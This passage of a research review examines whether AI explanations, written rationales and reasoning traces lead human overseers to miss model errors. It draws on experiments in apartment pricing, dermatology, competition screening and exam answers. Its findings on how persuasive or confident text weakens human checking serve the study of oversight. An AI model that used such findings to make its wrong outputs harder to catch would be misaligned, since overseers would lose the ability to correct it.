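In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that these problems have misled researchers about the benefits of seat belts. Crash tests and police records suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states suggest about 10%. Crash tests leave out drivers' reactions to being belted, and police records leave out drivers who avoided a crash. Maheshri and Winston therefore trust the lower figure, and think governments introduced belt laws too early because they believed the higher one. Mantzari's group draws the opposite policy lesson from the same uncertainty.

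The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. The lower one rests partly on a study by Cohen and Einav, who estimated that deaths inside cars fall by about 0.13% when the number of people wearing belts rises by 1%. A belt can reduce its wearer's risk by much more than that. Suppose half of all car occupants wear belts, wearers and non-wearers crash equally often, and a belt reduces the wearer's risk of death by 23%. Deaths are then 1 − 0.5 × 0.23, or 88.5% of what they would be without belts. If 1% more people buckle up, the share of wearers rises to 50.5% and deaths fall to 88.385%, a drop of about 0.13%.

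So the 40% to 60% range should be compared with a figure closer to 23% than to 10%. A substantial gap remains, but compensation is only one possible reason for it. If careful people were more likely to wear belts, police records would exaggerate the benefit of belts even with no change in anyone's driving.

### How much carries over to overseers

Vrolix concludes that changes in behaviour generally shrink the gains from road-safety programmes without eliminating them. Where researchers have found an offset, it has usually been less than half of the expected benefit. A partial offset is therefore a sensible starting guess for a new safety measure, but the research doesn't provide a figure that applies to radiologists or AI specialists. The estimates range from a full offset in Formula One to slightly more careful driving in Newfoundland, and none of them involves a person judging a machine's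 output.

The Munich study is the best model for a direct test. A hospital could randomly assign radiologists to read scans with or without explanations, and record the checks they make and the errors they miss. The test would need to include errors that the explanations cannot reveal, since a loss of vigilance would do the most harm in those cases.

The test would also have to run long enough to show how overseers' behavior changes. The effect of anti-lock brakes changed over more than a decade as drivers learned to use them, and overseers may also need time to learn what a tool can do. They might misread its explanations in the first weeks but still check everything, then a year later understand the explanations well but no longer check.

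## Do people miss more mistakes when they can see how a predictive model works?

The early experiments on this question were much shorter than the Munich taxi study. They took place online in a single sitting, with people who had no special training. Their advantage was that researchers could give everyone the same predictions and vary only how much of the model people saw.

### Pricing apartments

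Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to price apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. They ran four experiments and preregistered them, meaning that they put their hypotheses on record beforehand. The simplest version of the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

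Another version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For nearly all the apartments, the two versions gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. They practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each guess, and then priced twelve more without feedback. For each of those twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price.

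The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. One apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model priced it at about $1.5 million. It has no real price, but buyers seem unlikely to pay that much.

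People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected visible coefficients to help people notice such errors. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients gave an average price of $1.48 million, so they hardly corrected the model's price. The published statistics imply that people with visible coefficients moved about $37,000 less from the model's price than people with hidden ones. This effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary.

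Results for the two-bathroom apartment were less clear. Showing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people's guesses were from the model's price, but people who saw them guessed further from the real price. The results may differ because the first measure doesn't distinguish guesses above the model's price from guesses below it.

People who had no model priced this apartment more accurately than people who had any version of the model, although the model helped people price ordinary apartments. Some of the overreliance therefore came from seeing a prediction at all, as one would expect from automation bias.

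### Guessing first and flagging unusual cases

The other three experiments tested how much the result depended on the set-up. The last column of the table shows how much closer people stayed to the model's price when they could see its coefficients. The figures are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect for the three-bathroom apartment |
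|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | All prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartments | 0.00 |

The second experiment ruled out the possibility that New York's high prices had confused people. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people who had already priced an apartment themselves corrected the model equally well whether or not they could see its coefficients.

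In that experiment, the effect more likely disappeared because people priced the apartments first than because they no longer guessed the model's prediction. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients guessed the model's inflated price more accurately, and may then have anchored on it. But the fourth experiment also left out the guessing step, and the effect came back.

This supports having a radiologist record her own reading before she sees a tool's highlight, but the protection may wear off. In a small pilot, people saw the model after each guess instead of after all twelve. Those with the visible two-feature model soon made first guesses close to its predictions, apparently because they had learned the formula. Similarly, a radiologist who has used a tool for a year might look first at what it usually highlights, so her own reading would no longer be independent.

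The warning in the fourth experiment told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asked them to take this into account. It helped people correct the model, and those who saw the coefficients no longer did worse on the three-bathroom apartment. On an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, their disadvantage shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout.

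The researchers suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. This could work for cases that developers can anticipate or detect statistically. The experiment was an easy test, because the researchers already knew where the model would fail and warned people about exactly those apartments.

### Did people feel safer?

The apartment study is good evidence that showing people how a model works can increase overreliance, but it provides little evidence that risk compensation is the reason. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly, yet seeing the coefficients impaired error correction at least as much as in the first. This comparison is rough because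 the confidence ratings come from the ordinary apartments. Still, if a feeling of safety had caused the missed errors, one would expect it to show up in both experiments.

On ordinary apartments, people who could see the eight-feature model followed it less closely than the other groups did. If seeing the model had made them feel safer, they should have followed it more closely. In signal detection terms, this looks more like trouble telling good predictions from bad ones than a lower threshold for accepting them.

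The participants also had little reason to be careful, because they received a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of accuracy. An overseer who fears missing a bleed might study an odd case more closely than they did, with or without an explanation.

Comparing only average accuracy would have hidden the problem. On ordinary apartments in the first experiment, the average errors of the four groups with a model differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price. Some later studies report only averages. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people forecast demand for bikes. Their average error was 108.8 when they could see how the model worked and 115.9 when they could not. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it does not show whether people caught the model's worst mistakes.

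### Reviews and law-school questions

The apartment model was more accurate than the people using it, so on average they would have done better to copy it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed the same problem in earlier studies that found explanations helpful. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, an explanation can improve results just by making people follow the AI more often.

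Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Each participant either classified 50 reviews, of beer or of books, as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions.

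Some people worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI's answer. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, because no automated method produced reasonable ones. Some explanations also gave reasons for the second most likely answer. Each group had about 100 people, who earned more for correct answers. Those working on reviews also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by simply copying the AI.

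People were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time with this information, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on beer reviews (p = 0.24), book reviews (p = 0.22) or LSAT questions (p = 0.64).

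That average could hide two opposite effects. When the AI was right, people who saw an explanation of its answer did better than people who saw only its confidence score. When it was wrong, they did worse on beer reviews and the LSAT, but about 5% better on book reviews. In the main text, Bansal and colleagues report significance tests for the averages, but not separately for cases where the AI was right or wrong.

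The AI made only 8 mistakes on the beer reviews, 8 on the book reviews and 7 on the LSAT questions, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones. A hundred people per group is enough to measure how people respond to those particular mistakes, but different mistakes might have given another result. Because there were so few, overall accuracy could also stay the same even if explanations made people miss more of them. For example, a gain of 2 percentage points on the 42 reviews the AI got right in one task would offset a loss of 10.5 points on the 8 it got wrong.

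Book reviews may have been the exception because participants could see the AI failing on easy cases. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, and participants learned after each review whether they had answered correctly. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of people on the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. Overseers who seldom learn of their errors would not get this feedback.

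Researchers often cite the study for a stronger conclusion than its statistics support. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists it among studies showing that explanations increase agreement whether or not the model is correct. The cited study's abstract makes this claim, but the results for book reviews do not fit it, and the evidence from the other two tasks is only suggestive. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that explanations reduce overreliance.

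### Models with concepts that people can correct

Concept bottleneck models let people correct an explanation as well as look at it. For example, a doctor who thinks such a model is wrong to call a patch of skin scaly can change that concept and see whether the diagnosis changes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested such models with experts and lay people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

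The experts were 12 doctors with experience in dermatology, who each judged whether ten images showed melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the images, or 84 of the 120 cases, but the doctors agreed with its first diagnosis 77.5% of the time, or in 93 cases. They therefore accepted at least 9 of its 36 wrong diagnoses.

All the doctors could correct the concepts, but they did so for only about a quarter of the images. The table compares those images with the rest, and shows the same comparison for lay people who played Blackjack with a model's advice.

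| How often people agreed with the model | Doctors | Blackjack players |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, when they changed no concepts | 81.8% | 77.1% |
| First answer, when they changed a concept | 65.6% | 76.7% |
| Any of its answers, when they changed a concept | 78.1% | 86.7% |

Furby and colleagues conclude that the doctors trusted the model too much when they did not correct its concepts, and that correcting them brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy. The difference between 81.8% and 65.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in one direction. The test also appears to treat the 120 judgements as independent, although they came from 12 people.

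A bigger problem is that the direction of cause is unclear. The doctors chose when to make corrections, and a doctor who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to change the concepts behind it. The model may also have been more accurate on the images they left alone, so agreeing with it 81.8% of the time may be less excessive than it looks. Every doctor had concept explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations made them more accepting of the model's diagnoses.

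The Blackjack study did compare players who saw the model's concepts with players who saw only its advice. Its 104 players used a model that was either 98.9% or 81.3% accurate. Those who saw the concepts agreed with the model more often. They also made better moves, scoring 91.0% against 84.6% with the more accurate model and 81.4% against 78.1% with the less accurate one. Both models picked the best move more often than the players did alone, so greater agreement could explain the improvement by itself. Separate agreement rates for right and wrong advice would show whether it does, but Furby and colleagues do not report them.

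Players who corrected concepts agreed with the model more often than other players did (86.7% against 77.1%). But the 86.7% includes agreement with any answer the model gave, before or after the corrections, so these players had more chances to agree. Their agreement with its first answer was almost the same as other players'. Some may have adjusted the concepts until the model recommended the move they already wanted.

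### Did anyone check less?

These studies measured whether people accepted or corrected a model's outputs, but did not directly measure how much people checked them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* acknowledges that its experiments recorded nothing about how people reached their prices. A participant who accepted $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment may never have looked at the number of bedrooms, or may have noticed it and assumed the model had accounted for it. Hiding each feature until the participant clicked on it would have helped to distinguish these two cases.

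Bansal and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. One wrote of the AI, which the study called Marvin, "I looked at Marvin's review initially then speed read the review." These answers are the most direct sign in these studies that explanations can replace reading. A review that starts with praise and ends with a complaint would easily mislead someone who stops reading at the highlighted praise. But about 17% of those who used the explanations on reviews said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, and the researchers did not compare how thoroughly people read with and without highlights.

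The number of changes people made to concepts in Furby's study only partly shows how much they checked. Doctors who also had heat maps made 11 changes, while those without them made 82. This difference may not mean that heat maps reduced checking, because two doctors made nearly 60 of the changes, and the group with heat maps was, if anything, more accurate. Over time, blackjack players made fewer changes to concepts that the model had got right but kept correcting the ones it had got wrong, so they seem to have saved effort where checking was least useful.

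In a later study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight participants marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, with an AI's help. They took about twice as long when they could see how the AI worked. Some of the extra time must have gone on reading the explanations, so it doesn't show that they examined the recordings more closely. They were most accurate when they could see how the AI worked and used it to check their own marks, but six of the eight preferred to start with the AI's suggestions.

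## Do written explanations and visible reasoning make people accept wrong answers?

The people who priced apartments saw a model's coefficients, and most of those who judged reviews saw highlighted words. Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a formula and may be harder to doubt. Four recent experiments on how people respond to such text found some effects, but they were smaller and less consistent than the papers' abstracts suggest.

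### Lay people judging skin cancer

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, with and without advice from an AI that was wrong about two of them.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other three added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. One model made the diagnoses, and another, GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V each diagnosis and asked it to explain why the diagnosis was correct, even when it was wrong. The explanations therefore couldn't show how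 the diagnostic model had reached its answer.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures are changes in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, when they had the AI's advice. Only two answers were possible, so anyone who misjudged an image that the AI got wrong had given the same answer as the AI. Compared with having no advice, people therefore gave the AI's wrong answer about 15 more times per 100 judgements of these images when they saw only its diagnosis, and about 21 more times when they also saw a written explanation.

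The explanation itself accounts for the difference of 6.5 points. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate this effect at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. The effect is probably not due to chance, but it could be very small. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university statement on the published article, gives the same results for written explanations, rounded to a gain of 13% and a loss of 21%.

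Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right 83% of the time. Compared with a diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. They would do more harm than good if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, assuming people responded to a worse AI in the same way.

That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm about a mole usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy. Across all four displays, the AI's advice raised accuracy by about 11 points for harmless moles and 6 points overall. Half the images showed moles, so accuracy on melanoma must have risen by only about 1 point.

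Xu and colleagues found that the explanations misled people more often by applying medical criteria to ambiguous features than by inventing symptoms, which happened rarely. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation included the statement "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader could look at the mole, agree with that description and accept the wrong diagnosis without being any less careful than usual.

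Other results suggest that people did not weigh the text very carefully. When the AI was right but three dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, people who had a written explanation did about 12 points better than those who had a heat map. They were right to follow the AI, but the text had given them little reason to. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had written the explanation.

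### Were the physicians really resistant?

Xu's team ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each image, which could show Lyme disease, eczema or one of about thirty other conditions. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by about 21 points. Bare diagnoses helped most, adding about 26 points, and written explanations helped least, adding about 18, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Wrong advice made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong.

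The accuracy figures only weakly support this conclusion. On their own, the physicians diagnosed about one case in nine correctly, and a physician who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by adopting the AI's wrong diagnosis. Unless they were much better at the cases the AI got wrong, their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points, as the lay people's did. Counting how often they typed in the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

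The researchers tried to allow for the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if their answers were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (p = 0.04). But someone who can't recognise a disease will also be right only when the AI is, so part of this gap may reflect the physicians' greater knowledge.

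The same problem affects the finding that people who defer to the AI are those who most need help. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time without the AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. Each person saw only two wrong diagnoses, and someone who is bad at the task is more likely to get both cases wrong even without deferring.

Written explanations did have one clear benefit for physicians, making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the AI. This could matter in a clinic, where a physician who is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

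### Answering before seeing the AI

In each experiment, half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's diagnosis first, then reconsidered their answer while the AI's was hidden. According to the paper's abstract, seeing the AI's diagnosis first led to worse outcomes in both experiments when the AI was wrong.

The detailed results are much weaker. By the second round, accuracy differed between the two orders by half a point for lay people (p = 0.65) and 2 points for physicians (p = 0.57). These figures cover all the images, so they could hide a loss of accuracy on those the AI got wrong. The share of deferential lay people was about 8 points higher when the AI came first, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

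The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those given written explanations. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in their resistance. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so the increase amounts to about four people.

The apartment study remains the better reason to have overseers answer first. Xu's study points in the same direction but adds little weight.

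### Screening ideas without a right answer

Overseers often have to judge outputs that no test can verify. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. The screeners made 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should go on to the next stage.

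GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each entry. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with a written rationale. The table, from *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. In the first column, the screeners had not seen the recommendation, so they reached any matching decisions independently.

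| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the effect came from the recommendation alone. Adding a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, but raised agreement by about 5 points when it recommended rejection.

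The effect of the rationale also depended on the grounds for rejection. Rationales made no significant difference on factual criteria, such as whether the entrant had built a prototype. On matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, screeners followed GPT-4 about 12 percentage points more often when they had a rationale. One plausible reason is that a screener can look for a prototype in the application but has no equally definite way to check an argument about quality.

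Nobody knows whether the rejected ideas would have succeeded, so the researchers judged the quality of decisions by comparing them with those of an independent expert panel. The panel had four members, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the latest version. A "wrong" decision in this study is one that disagrees with the panel, which could be mistaken.

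The results for decision quality changed between versions. In the 2025 version, screeners with either kind of AI help outperformed those without it, and rationales did not improve their performance further. In the latest version, bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not, as Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. In both versions, rationales made people follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions more than bare recommendations did.

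In the latest version, rationales substantially increased the number of good entries that screeners rejected. According to Okoone's summary, they also reduced the number of weak entries that screeners let through. So the rationales made screeners stricter, which is useful in some settings but was probably harmful in this competition. External judges review every entry that passes the first stage, so they can catch weak ones, but nobody reviews the good entries that screeners reject.

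The effects were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 other screeners, most of whom were students. But the researchers counted staff, reviewers and sponsors of MIT Solve as experts. These people knew the competition well but did not necessarily know more than the others about health technology, so the result does not contradict the idea that a physician's knowledge helps.

Screeners in this study had a timer that counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry, and they took about as long with rationales as without. GPT-4 wrote around 200 words on each of five criteria, so screeners who read much of this text must have had less time to check the entry itself.

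Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given a rationale. In the latest version of their paper, they argue that rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification" (quoted in Wright). The clicks are consistent with this, but as with the doctors who corrected a model's concepts, the screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted the model.

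### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

Unlike GPT-4's rationales, which were written to justify a recommendation, reasoning traces often include false starts and second thoughts. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces with other kinds of text.

The participants were high-school graduates, who judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

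Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The first two columns of figures show how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. The third shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust. The last gives d′, the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, calculated from the first two columns.

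| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

In the paper's table, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong, was slightly higher than that of people who saw two-sided arguments. These results do not support the abstract's claims that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right from wrong.

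The description fits the one-sided argument better. People who saw that argument accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and their threshold for accepting an answer fell from −0.18 to −0.42. But they accepted only about 4 more wrong answers per hundred than people who saw no explanation.

The paper's own figures vary a little. In another table, Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. People who saw a trace had an accuracy of 60.4% and accepted 76.0% of right answers, so they rejected 2 × 60.4 − 76.0, or 44.8%, of wrong answers and accepted about 55%. The same calculation gives about 53% with no explanation, 58% with a one-sided argument and 47% with arguments on both sides. On these figures,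 traces led people to accept about 2 more wrong answers per hundred than they did with no explanation, whereas the earlier figures showed no increase.

All of these differences are small for a study of this size. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups would have to be about 14 points to be statistically significant, and probably more, because each person made several of the judgements. The largest difference from the group with no explanation is 7 points, for the two-sided arguments, so this experiment doesn't establish that two-sided arguments work, though they are a promising idea.

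False trust was highest with no explanation, although the paper's introduction also states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it compared with no explanation. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust to participants knowing too little to judge an answer by itself. That is probably correct, since those who saw only the answer were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. But it also means that every kind of explanation helped people somewhat.

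Participants' ratings suggest how a trace might help. They judged 87% of answers to be right when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, but only 36% when they said it had not. Their judgements were more accurate when they said the trace had not helped (67% against 56%). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, and a muddled trace may have shown people that the model was having trouble with the question.

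Summaries seem to have weakened that clue. When people found a summary unhelpful, their judgements were right only 58% of the time. The numbers are small, but the possibility deserves a larger test because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users summaries instead of the full traces.

Two-sided arguments have a different weakness, because the case against an answer may be unrelated to any real mistake. A second DeepSeek model wrote both sides, in up to 250 words each. In the paper's example, the answer to a calculus problem is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to divide by two. Overall, people still accepted more right answers with two-sided arguments than with no explanation. People who said they already knew the solution may be an exception. They judged answers correctly 62% of the time with two-sided arguments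 and 80% with no explanation, although few judgements fell into this category.

The best kind of text also depends on how often the model is wrong. When half of the answers were wrong, people judged 60.4% of them correctly with either traces or two-sided arguments. If their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 72% correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments. They would still accept more of the wrong answers with traces, so two-sided arguments could be better where missing an error would do serious harm.

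### Noticing flaws in the reasoning

Visible reasoning can help overseers only if they notice when it goes wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people recruited online. Each person saw one example: an image, a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning.

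GPT-4V wrote sound reasoning for each situation. The researchers left some of it unchanged and edited the rest to omit a necessary step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. They asked people whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The last column shows how many people missed an error and gave a rating of at least 5 out of 7 for agreement or trust.

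| Reasoning | Reported an error | Missed it and rated the AI highly |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | n/a |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |

People noticed most contradictions and fabrications, but only 39% noticed omissions. Even that figure is probably too high, because about 15% of people reported an error in sound reasoning, so some of those who flagged a missing step may also have been guessing. The researchers had also asked everyone directly whether there was an error, and people would probably notice fewer errors when nobody asks.

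An omission is harder to find than a contradiction because the reader has to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating. But when they examined the unedited reasoning of six models, omissions were also the most common flaw, accounting for roughly 56% to 68% of the examples.

Language models that check other models' reasoning had the same difficulty. The six models caught 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. Their performance depended heavily on the prompt. A general question about errors caught 31% of omissions, and a prompt that described the types of error caught 79%. Both raised false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% of them but raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

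Park's team also varied the tone, using words such as "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" in others. People reported errors in 50% of hedged versions, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. After adjustment, a confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one.

Those percentages seem to cover sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning. The average across all four kinds of reasoning in the table is about 48%, close to the figures for tone, while the average for the three flawed kinds is 58%. Some of the fall could therefore be fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so a confident tone probably did make people miss some real errors.

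Tone had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system. This counts against risk compensation as the explanation, because people became less critical without reporting more trust. It also means a company could not detect the problem by asking its overseers how much they trust a tool.

People who missed an error agreed with the verdict about as much as people who had read sound reasoning, and considerably more than those who had noticed the error. Missing the error may have kept them from doubting the verdict, or they may have agreed with it from the start and so read the reasoning less critically.

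The study had no group that saw verdicts without the reasoning, so it can't show whether visible reasoning made people accept more wrong verdicts. It does show that many participants failed to notice when the reasoning was flawed.

### Who is affected, and how strongly?

The best evidence of harm concerns lay people who read a fluent, one-sided case for a wrong answer. In Xu's study, adding a written explanation to the diagnosis led them to accept about 5 to 7 more wrong diagnoses per hundred. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Palod and colleagues cite, also found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

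The AI's answer influences people more than its explanation does. In Xu's study, wrong advice given as a bare diagnosis did about 70% as much harm to lay people as wrong advice with an explanation. In Lane's study, when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry, agreement rose by 27 points, about 22 of which came from the recommendation alone. Removing the explanations but keeping the recommendations would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

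The evidence on trained overseers is mixed. Wrong advice barely reduced the accuracy of the physicians in Xu's study, but they had little accuracy to lose. The experts in Lane's study were swayed as easily as the students, but the questions were partly matters of taste. The form of the explanation may also matter, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with physicians.

Reasoning traces look less harmful than arguments written to defend an answer. Palod's participants accepted at most 2 more wrong answers per hundred when they could see a trace, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those traces came from a model that was wrong half the time and sometimes visibly struggled. Wrong answers would be harder to catch if the trace read smoothly and left out the decisive step, and Park's results suggest that most readers would accept them.

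## Why would an explanation reduce checking?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations might lead people to miss errors, and only some of them involve less checking. For example, a reader who accepts a smooth but faulty argument may not have checked it, or may have checked it and still found it convincing.

The account closest to risk compensation is that people deliberately save effort. They check an output when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Suppose a reviewer earns 50 cents for each right answer and thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time. If a check always reveals the right answer, she expects to gain an average of 10 cents from it (0.2 × 50). She will check if she values the effort at less than that, say at 5 cents.

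An explanation could change either side of this comparison. If it convinces her that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, a check is worth just 2.5 cents to her, so she stops checking, which would be risk compensation. But if the explanation also makes checking so easy that she values the effort at only 1 cent, she will keep checking.

The other accounts do not depend on such a calculation. People may treat any explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of its content. They may overlook an error because they have too much to read, or a plausible argument may persuade them. They may also overrate their understanding and stop looking too soon. The table shows how two changes to an experiment could help distinguish these accounts.

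| Account | If more depends on the answer | If the explanation is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | People check more and miss fewer errors | No effect, unless it makes errors seem less likely |
| Sign of competence | Unclear | People accept more wrong outputs |
| Overload | Little improvement | No effect, as there is little to read |
| Persuasion | Little improvement | No effect, as there is no argument |
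| Overrated understanding | Little improvement | People accept more wrong outputs if they feel they understand |

The accounts can also overlap. Someone who takes any explanation as a sign of competence may think errors are unlikely, and so save effort by checking less.

### Mazes, effort and pay

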